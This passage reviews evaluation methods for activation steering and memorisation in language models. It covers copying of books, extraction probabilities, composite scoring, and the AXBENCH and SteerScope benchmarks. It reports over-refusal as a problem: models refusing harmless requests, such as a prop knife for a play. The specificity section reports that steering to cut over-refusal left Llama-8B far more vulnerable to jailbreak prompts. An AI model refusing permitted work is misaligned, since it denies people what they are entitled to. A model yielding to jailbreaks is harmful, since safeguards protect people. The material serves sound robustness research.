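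The fine-tuned models won about 74% of the comparisons judged by 28 trained writers and 80% of those judged by 516 general readers. When the models were only prompted, the trained writers clearly preferred the human imitations, and the general readers showed no significant preference.

The researchers checked for copying by calculating how much of each generated passage came from phrases in the author's books. The share ranged from 0% to 10.2%.

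| Author | Share of words in matching phrases | Matching words | Matching phrases | Average phrase length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazuo Ishiguro | 10.2% | 20 | 4 | 5 words |
| Colson Whitehead | 9.2% | 30 | 2 | 15 words |
| Han Kang | 2.5% | 5 | 1 | 5 words |
| George Saunders | 0% | 0 | 0 | – |

The Ishiguro passage has the highest percentage of overlap, but its four five-word phrases could easily be ordinary English. At least one of the two matching phrases in the Whitehead passage must have 15 words or more, which is much harder to explain by chance.

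Five of the 30 passages had no matching phrases. The models beat the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors, so they must have done so for at least four of those five. Good imitation therefore doesn't require copying phrases of this length.

Each generated passage also overlapped little with the original it imitated, with ROUGE-L scores from 0.16 to 0.23. The imitations were about as close to the original wording as GPT-4o's summaries of passages from novels, for which Liu and colleagues found an average ROUGE-L of 0.19.

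But these figures don't measure how often the models copied, because the researchers had already replaced any output that reproduced part of the original passage and checked the replacements by hand. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing, which could have broken up some matches. Replacing the copied passages was sensible for a study of style, since readers who can see the original might rate an imitation more highly for repeating it. An estimate of copying would have to count the discarded passages too.

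### What happens when nobody removes the copies

Liu and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on authors' books, then measured how much the models reproduced of books outside the fine-tuning data. Average coverage was 35.2% when the held-out book was by the same author, and 48.5% when the models were fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on another author's book. Both figures are well above the 11.1% chance baseline.

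Most of this coverage came from short matches, however.

| Length of matching run | Share of coverage, same author | Share of coverage, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

If we count only runs of at least ten words, average coverage falls to roughly 4% for the same author and 11% for other authors. Coverage also varies widely between books. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, which stock phrases could not explain.

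The copied text must have come from pretraining, since the test books were not in the fine-tuning data. A comparison of different fine-tuning data also supports this. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the pretraining corpora, led to about as much copying from *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led to very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real books makes it easier for a model to reproduce other books it has already memorised.

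Checking steered text for copying from the steering examples can't replace a search of the pretraining corpus. A researcher who steers a model towards Murakami's style might search the outputs for sentences from the Murakami texts used as steering examples, find none, and miss a page copied from another novelist.

The developers of these three models have not published their pretraining data, so the evidence that the models trained on the books is circumstantial. Of the 81 test books, 80 appear in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. The models also tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, which suggests that their developers used similar sources.

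### Copying that word matching misses

Small edits can hide a copy from an exact search. Liu and colleagues took the longest runs that the models had reproduced from each book and searched for them in two collections of web text totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. An exact search missed about 90% of the runs longer than 150 words. When they ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% were still missing.

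*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) used a Bloom filter to stop a model from writing sequences that occur in its training data. Blocking exact copies is not enough, because a model can still produce a close variant.

Paraphrase is harder still to detect. Here is a paraphrase of the steering sentence about the bridge:

"Since 1937 drivers have had six lanes for crossing from San Francisco to Marin County on the Golden Gate Bridge."

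The paraphrase repeats nearly all the information in the original, but only one of its 17 4-grams (the name of the bridge) matches. The good soup recipe copies nothing, but its longest matching run is also four words.

A story can also copy a plot or a set of characters without copying any sentences. *CopyBench* (2024) separates literal copying, where the output contains nearly identical text, from non-literal copying, where the resemblance is more abstract. Its test for non-literal copying has models write original stories, then checks whether the events and characters resemble those in well-known copyrighted fiction. A chance baseline is especially important here because many unrelated stories share plot elements, such as an orphan who goes away to school.

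Comparing each output only with the passage it was supposed to resemble can also miss text copied from elsewhere in the same book. When Liu and colleagues asked fine-tuned models for one part of a book, the models sometimes reproduced another. These cases accounted for 39.9% of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's.

Filters can hide copying too. Gemini often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. An empty reply has no overlap with anything, so counting it as original text would make the model look less prone to copying than it is. Studies should report how many replies a filter blocked.

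### The probability of an exact continuation

Overlap measures depend on what the model happened to write. An extraction test instead gives the model the beginning of a known passage and checks whether it can produce the rest. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models this way to measure how much they had memorised of 200 books from Books3.

The usual test uses a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation. Older versions generate one reply and check whether it matches exactly. Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability of the exact continuation instead:

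p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

A single pass through the model gives the probabilities of all 50 tokens in the continuation, so researchers can calculate their product, p, without generating any text. p is tiny unless nearly every token has a very high probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, p was 35.2% in the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, so someone who repeatedly gave that model the prefix would get the exact continuation in about one attempt in three.

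Cooper and colleagues count a continuation as memorised if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. They checked this threshold with books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. In one novel, no continuation reached even 10⁻¹³%, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Chance matches are therefore very unlikely to pass the threshold, though some memorised text probably falls below it.

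To cover a whole book, the researchers move the start of the prefix forward ten characters at a time and repeat the test. The next table shows how much of two books lies in continuations whose probability is above different thresholds.

| Model and book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
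| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

All the books in the table were in both models' training data, so evidence that a model trained on a book does not prove that it memorised the book. A low average can also hide heavy memorisation of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3, but nearly all of *Harry Potter*.

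Extraction tests measure what a model can reproduce when given the right beginning, while overlap measures what it does reproduce in ordinary use. For example, Llama 3.1 70B could write thousands of soup recipes without quoting *Harry Potter*, even if it could reproduce passages from the book when given their openings. Extraction tests also require access to the model's token probabilities and a guess about which text to test, and a single changed word can make p fall sharply even if the model has memorised the rest of the passage.

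The same calculation could detect effects of steering too small to show up in a sample of outputs. A researcher could give the model the first half of a steering example and calculate p for the second half, with and without the vector. If steering doubled the probability of each of ten tokens, p would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But a bridge vector would make most sentences about the bridge more probable, so the researcher should run the same test on bridge sentences that were not steering examples. Only a larger rise for the steering examples would suggest that the vector encodes their wording.

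### Steering to reduce recitation

Steering can also make a model recite less memorised text. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B for the opening lines of 40 famous novels, with and without steering. They ran 100 experiments, each with a randomly chosen sparse autoencoder feature, one of three layers and a steering strength between −100 and 100.

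Suri and colleagues measure recitation by dividing the length of the longest common sequence by the length of the real opening, similar to the R in ROUGE-L. This score dropped sharply at strengths above 50 in either direction. The drop occurred at all three layers and didn't depend on any particular feature. They suggest that any sufficiently strong disturbance can interrupt recitation.

Steering may interrupt recitation in particular or writing in general. To test which, the researchers also asked the model to paraphrase 50 sentences from news articles. BERTScore and METEOR compare a paraphrase with reference sentences, and higher scores are better. The last column gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model, and lower is better.

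| Steered layer | BERTScore | METEOR | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.42 | 33.61 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 42.18 | 13.94 | 2.17 |
| 20 | 46.04 | 17.63 | 1.80 |
| 31 | 50.29 | 21.93 | 1.79 |

Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.9 on average, which Suri and colleagues call a slight degradation. That seems to understate it, since METEOR fell by 35% even at the best layer. These averages also include weak steering, which barely affected the model's performance on other tasks. The degradation was probably greater at the strengths that reduced recitation.

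The sample outputs include both fluent and broken text. When steered with a feature for San Francisco and its landmarks, the model replaced the opening of *Harry Potter* with a foggy morning in San Francisco. When steered with a feature for distressing experiences, it produced a jumble of words about pain and terrible things. Both replies avoid recitation, but only the first would be useful to a reader.

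A low score could also mean that the model could no longer follow the request. A simple control would be to put a new passage in the prompt and ask the steered model to repeat it. If it failed at that too, the drop in recitation would be weak evidence about memorisation. The measure also needs a chance baseline because, like ROUGE-L, it can give unrelated sentences a moderate score.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a more selective method. It uses one direction in the activations as a probe and another for steering, with a calibrated gate to control when they apply. This could leave most replies unchanged, making it easier to reduce recitation without damaging the model's other writing.

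Even a successful vector doesn't remove the memorised text, because the weights stay the same and the recitation can return when someone turns the steering off. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training can hide memorisation in a similar way. In Llama 3.1 405B, coverage of the test books reached 92.0% before Meta trained the model to follow instructions. Coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-following version, but rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further fine-tuning on Murakami's novels.

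## Combining the scores and choosing the steering strength

Stronger steering often improves one score at the expense of another. In the recitation experiments, for example, the strengths that stopped Gemma from quoting novels probably damaged its paraphrases too. To rank methods, or to choose a strength for one method, researchers usually combine several scores into one, and the formula can change which method ranks first.

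### The harmonic mean

Wu and colleagues combine the concept score C, the instruction score I and the fluency score F with a harmonic mean:

composite = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The composite is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. A reply with scores of (2, 2, 1) gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5, and a reply with (2, 0, 2) gets 0. The good soup recipe gets 2, and the gibberish gets 0. The plain recipe also gets 0, even though it is well written, because it never mentions the bridge.

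Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, so the composite for a single reply can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Raising a single rating from 0 to 1 can change the composite a lot. For example, if the judge raises the instruction score in (2, 0, 2) by one grade, the composite jumps from 0 to 1.5. Judges and people often differ by a grade, so the composite for a single reply is much less certain than it looks.

An average composite score also does not show how a method fails. An average of 0.24 over 100 replies could mean that 12 replies were perfect and 88 scored 0, or that 24 replies got 1 on every rating and 76 scored 0. Reporting the three separate averages and the share of zeros alongside the composite would help readers distinguish these cases.

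### Averaging before or after combining

Suppose a method produces two replies. One is fluent prose about the bridge that ignores the request for soup, with scores of (2, 0, 2). The other is the plain recipe, with (0, 2, 2). If we take the harmonic mean of each reply's scores first, both replies get 0 and the average is 0. If we average each score across the replies first, we get (1, 1, 2), and the harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5), or 1.2. The second calculation makes the method seem fairly successful, although it never produced a recipe that mentions the bridge.

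Averaging first never gives a lower result than combining first. The two results differ most when different replies fail in different ways, which tends to happen when steering works only some of the time.

Yang and colleagues combine the scores for each reply before averaging. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead averages each score over the five test instructions for a concept and then takes the harmonic mean. Scores from the two procedures are not directly comparable, even though both use the ratings from *AXBENCH*.

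Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) warned in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, which introduced the STRAP rewriting system, that trivial systems can score well when style, meaning and fluency are averaged separately. Suppose a system copies the input half the time and otherwise returns a random sentence in the target style. The copies have the right meaning but the wrong style, and the random sentences have the right style but the wrong meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages are 0.5 for style, 0.5 for meaning and 1 for fluency, and their product is 0.25. A system that scored 0.6 on all three measures for every sentence would get only 0.216. If we multiply the three scores for each sentence before averaging, the trivial system gets 0.

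### Other formulas

The next table compares the harmonic mean with four alternatives. For the product, each score is divided by 2 so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Product | Every score at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.25 | Pass |
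| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | Pass |
| 2, 0, 2 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Fail |

The arithmetic mean is the only method that can give a reply a score above zero when it fails completely on one rating, and it can rank that reply above one that is adequate on every rating. A threshold is easy to explain because the result is the share of replies that pass, but a barely adequate reply counts the same as a perfect one.

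The harmonic and geometric means are close enough that people confuse them. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) describes the *AXBENCH* score as a geometric mean. It reports scores of about 1.15 for its own method on two Gemma models, next to 0.606 and 0.624 for an earlier method, RePS. The RePS figures match published *AXBENCH* results, which are harmonic means.

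The formula can't explain much of this gap, because the geometric mean of a single reply's scores is at most 6% higher than the harmonic mean. A bigger problem is that the methods were tested on different material. Becker and colleagues used topics such as wealth-seeking and self-awareness, and describe a judge that rates replies from 1 to 5. The RePS scores come from the 500 concepts in *AXBENCH* and ratings from 0 to 2. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for the paper's claimed improvement of more than 89%.

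Shen and colleagues use a product for their Shakespearean replies. They multiply the style accuracy by the similarity in meaning to the original reply and by a fluency score:

fluency = 1 / (1 + log of perplexity)

The paper's own method scores 0.975 × 0.840 × 0.268 = 0.219. This is better than it looks, because the fluency formula keeps every score low. With a natural logarithm, a perplexity of 20 gives a fluency of only 0.25, so the product would be 0.25 even with perfect style and meaning.

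The low fluency scores don't affect the ranking by product, because doubling every method's fluency would double every product. They do affect the next step, where Shen and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the product and the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. The harmonic mean depends most on the smaller number, so changing the scale of one score can reverse a ranking, as happens with two of the methods in their comparison.

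| Method | Product of style, meaning and fluency | Truthful and informative | Combined score | Combined score with fluency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Steer | 0.062 | 0.236 | 0.098 | 0.162 |
| Vector Prompt | 0.183 | 0.083 | 0.115 | 0.136 |

The replies are the same in the last column, but LLM Steer now beats Vector Prompt. The *AXBENCH* scores avoid this problem because all three use the same scale, although a 1 for fluency may not be as bad as a 1 for concept fidelity.

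### Choosing the strength

Researchers can use a composite score to choose the steering strength. When Wu and colleagues increased the strength, the instruction score fell for every method. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers they tested, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. The best composite score therefore tends to come from a moderate strength, where the concept is visible but the reply still answers the question.

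*AXBENCH* picks the best of its 14 strengths on five instructions and tests it on the other five, which prevents a large selection bias. Suppose a method produces a usable reply one time in ten at every strength, and that usable replies score 1.5 and the rest score 0. Its true average is then 0.15, but with only five replies per strength, some strengths will look better than others by luck. If each reply succeeds or fails independently, the best of the 14 strengths will average about 0.54 on the instructions used to choose it. Its expected average on five new instructions is still 0.15.

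Reporting the best score on the test instructions would favour activation steering over prompting, because prompting has no strength to adjust. It would also favour methods with many settings over methods with few.

The split also makes the choice of strength noisy, because it rests on only five replies. Researchers will often pick a strength that isn't the best, and the score on the other five instructions then understates what the method could do with more careful tuning.

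Some studies still report the best score from the same prompts they used to choose the strength. In their study of embedding spaces, Cowley and colleagues give each vector its highest composite score across all the strengths they tried. Their low scores for Fahrenheit temperatures are averages of these maximums, so those vectors are probably even weaker than they look. This upward bias matters less here than it would in a comparison of methods, because they use the scores mainly to check that the vectors work.

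Cowley and colleagues could test two larger models at only nine steering strengths and on six prompts, so they recalculated Gemma's scores from the same strengths and prompts. Otherwise, Gemma's extra strengths would have given it more chances of a high maximum by luck, though its extra prompts would also have made each average less noisy.

Yang and colleagues also choose the strength on their evaluation set, and they acknowledge that this may make the results slightly optimistic. The effect should be much smaller because they choose one strength per method instead of one per concept. For most methods, they average the scores of 5,000 replies at each strength, from 500 concepts with ten instructions each. If composite scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of this average is about 0.01, or somewhat more because replies for the same concept are alike, so choosing the strength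 with the highest average should inflate the result only a little.

However, a single strength puts a method at a disadvantage if it needs weak steering for some concepts and strong steering for others, because a compromise will work badly for both. The choice between the two procedures depends on how people will use the method. Someone who steers towards one concept can tune the strength for it, while a service that lets users name any concept may need one default.

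### Rankings on AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues found that prompting beat every activation method on average. The next table gives their average composite scores, out of 2, for six methods.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
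| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

LoReFT fine-tunes a model by learning small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a single vector to detect a concept and steer towards it. Both methods use gradient descent to learn from the steering examples, unlike the difference of means.

Even prompting gets less than half of the maximum score. Its score rises by half from the smaller model to the larger one, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. The scores of the two simplest activation methods hardly change. Prompting's lead could be even greater in today's much stronger models, but results from two small models from 2024 are weak evidence for that.

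Wu and colleagues also compared methods one concept at a time. The difference of means had an average score 45% higher than the autoencoder features, but it won on only 58.7% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. Its advantage is therefore less consistent than one would expect from the averages.

The public leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain has since added stronger methods. In November 2025, HyperSteer, which trains a network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, was first with an average of 0.917. That average covers only two of the four combinations of model and layer. Prompting averages 0.903 on the same two, so HyperSteer's lead is 0.014 rather than the 0.023 difference between their leaderboard averages. RePS, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, averaged 0.720 over all four combinations and beat prompting in one of them.

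Prompting had scored higher than all activation methods on the *AXBENCH* composite, but Yang and colleagues reported that A-PSR, a 2026 method, beats it on both the composite and the concept score. A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a steering prompt on the activations, and adjusts its strength for each token.

Developers can also build a model to be steerable from the start. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model called Mancelle-3B with a separate input for features of the text to come. The model can read this input while it writes, but the prompt cannot change the input. Steering had a stronger effect on Mancelle-3B than prompting or activation steering had on a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, and was competitive with steering of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Because the method requires training a new model, researchers cannot add it to Gemma-2 to compare it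 with the methods on the leaderboard.

### Selecting better features

The poor result for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to the choice of features. When Wu and colleagues chose the features that best detected each concept, the score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Arad and colleagues' explanation is that some features respond to a concept in the input text, others steer the output toward it, and few do both well. When they amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school".

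To find features that affect the output, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most directly. They then amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and find which listed token is now most likely to come next. The output score is roughly the increase in the probability of a listed token. A feature that raises this probability from nearly zero to 0.3 scores about 0.3.

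They tested the selection on Gemma-2-9B with the *AXBENCH* concepts.

| Sparse autoencoder features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In Arad and colleagues' experiments, selection raised the score at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546, a factor of 1.9. They describe the improvement as nearly threefold, measured from the original score of 0.191. At layer 31, selection improved the score by a factor of only 1.2, and three quarters of the rise over the original score came before any selection.

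Several differences could explain why the unselected features did better than in the original study. Arad and colleagues averaged the scores before combining them, which can only raise the combined score. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and took most of their instructions from other datasets. They chose the strength by counting how often the listed tokens appeared and dividing by perplexity, rather than by using the judge's ratings.

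Discarding a feature also removes its concept from the average, because each *AXBENCH* concept comes with one feature. The score of 0.546 therefore covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. Some of the discarded concepts may have been hard for every method. A fair comparison would rescore the other methods on the remaining concepts, or find a better feature for each discarded concept.

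A separate test supports selecting features by output score. On a different set of prompts, features with an output score of at least 0.9 produced 1.1 to 1.4 listed tokens per text, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for all features. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is slightly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens, but it shows that a quick check on one short prompt can predict how often those tokens appear in longer text.

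### Plotting efficacy against side effects

A composite of three ratings can't reveal damage that none of them measures. In SteerScope, a benchmark of 23 methods, Yang and colleagues therefore keep the concept score separate and compare it with 11 measures of side effects, including the instruction and fluency scores and tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and safety. The other three of the benchmark's 15 measures cover use in other languages and dependence on the steering examples.

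For each side effect, they calculate how far steering lowers the score, as a share of the scale:

side effect = (unsteered score − steered score) / length of the scale

They reverse the sign for measures where a higher score is worse, then average all 11. Suppose steering lowers fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, and knowledge from 0.70 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. As fractions of their scales, the two side effects are 0.20 and 0.05. If nothing else changes, the average side effect is 0.25/11, or about 0.02.

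The resulting plot shows the concept score on the horizontal axis and the average side effect on the vertical axis. Each steering strength is a point, so an adjustable method forms a curve. A method clearly beats prompting only if one of its points is both further right and lower than prompting's. No activation method had such a point on Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B.

A-PSR had a higher concept score than prompting, but also more side effects. At its chosen strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs the concept in nearly every reply might accept the additional side effects, particularly since prompting has no strength setting to increase.

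The instruction and fluency scores reflect part of the damage. The next table gives changes from unsteered Gemma-2-2B, measured with English instructions on 50 concepts.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in instruction score | Loss in fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
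| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With this model, HyperSteer beat prompting by about 0.01 on the leaderboard, but it scores lower than prompting on all three ratings here. Yang and colleagues used different steering examples, had another model write the prompts and gave HyperSteer the same strength for all concepts. Such changes are evidently enough to reverse a lead that small.

Yang and colleagues also kept the strength fixed and tried instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31, as in English, but the loss in the instruction score grew from 0.27 to 0.61. The improvement in the composite fell to 46% of its English value, while prompting kept all of its improvement. A strength chosen on one kind of instruction may therefore be too strong for another, even if the concept score does not change.

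### Weighting the side effects

An equal-weight average can hide a serious problem. If steering raised the share of harmful requests a model answers from 5% to 60% and changed nothing else, the average side effect would be 0.55/11, or 0.05. This is less than half the figure for A-PSR, but most developers would refuse to release such a model. Improvements can also cancel out damage, since they count as negative side effects. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on the knowledge test.

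Equal weights also give some subjects more influence than others. Two of the 11 measures come from one test of social bias, so bias counts twice as much as mathematics. Merging those two measures would have raised every other weight. The measures also differ in how far they can fall. A model that guesses on a test with two possible answers still gets about half right, so its score can't drop as far as a fluency score can. Multiple-choice tests therefore tend to lower the average side effect.

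Yang and colleagues tested whether their main result depended on equal weights by redoing the comparison with a million random sets of weights for each of three patterns. The table shows how often no other method beat prompting on both the concept score and side effects.

| Pattern of weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any set of weights equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
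| Most weight on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result is robust for anyone who cares about many side effects, but less certain for someone who cares about only one or two, because an activation method may do better on those. These percentages also don't allow for measurement errors in the 11 scores.

The measures don't all rank the methods the same way. The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other side effects, so a method could have a good average and still be a poor choice for an application where unnecessary refusals are the main complaint. Showing all 11 results next to the average would let readers apply their own weights.

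### Specificity

Steering is specific if it changes only the intended behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it still preserves those related behaviours when prompts are unusual or adversarial.

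Their example is a model that refuses too much, such as one that won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should reduce these refusals without making the model answer harmful requests. They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The versions of all five methods shown here included a safeguard to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

The results below are for Llama-8B-Instruct with partial orthogonalisation, one of these methods. It removes the part of the activations associated with false refusals and is meant to leave genuine refusals unchanged.

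| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The last row shows that the steered model is much easier to trick with jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. The steering would look successful from the first four rows alone. Averaging the changes in the last four rows would give a drop of less than 7 points, even though safety under attack fell by 25.

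In all 20 combinations of model and method, safety with jailbreak prompts fell by between 5 and 30 points, while safety on ordinary harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5. Goyal and Daumé also reviewed the evaluations of 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Only two had tested control specificity, and none had tested robust specificity.

SteerScope fills only part of this gap. It tests steered models on harmful requests, but its description doesn't mention adding jailbreak prompts to those requests, so the result seems closer to control specificity than to robust specificity. Its concepts also have little to do with safety, so any weakening of refusals is a broader side effect.

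For many *AXBENCH* concepts, it isn't clear which related behaviour the steering should preserve. Goyal and Daumé object that the benchmark rewards a model for including a concept even where it makes no sense. A researcher steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge could test control specificity by asking it about other bridges. If its answers place the Brooklyn Bridge in San Francisco, the steering has damaged related knowledge, but none of the benchmark's three ratings would necessarily fall.

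### Overlap in composite scores

None of these composite scores includes overlap with training text, so the soup recipe that copies a steering example still gets the maximum harmonic mean of 2.

Adding originality as a fourth score would not help much. The recitation shares 36% of its 4-grams with the steering sentence, so its originality is 64%, or 1.29 on a scale from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean of its four scores (2, 2, 2 and 1.29) is 1.76, still higher than the 1.5 for an original recipe with one clumsy phrase.

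A limit on the longest run of shared words would work better. For example, a reply could get 0 if it shared more than 12 consecutive words with any steering example. The recitation, with a run of 19 words, would score 0, and the good recipe, with a run of four, would keep its score of 2. The right limit depends on the concept, and researchers could set it from the shared runs they find in other human writing on the same topic.
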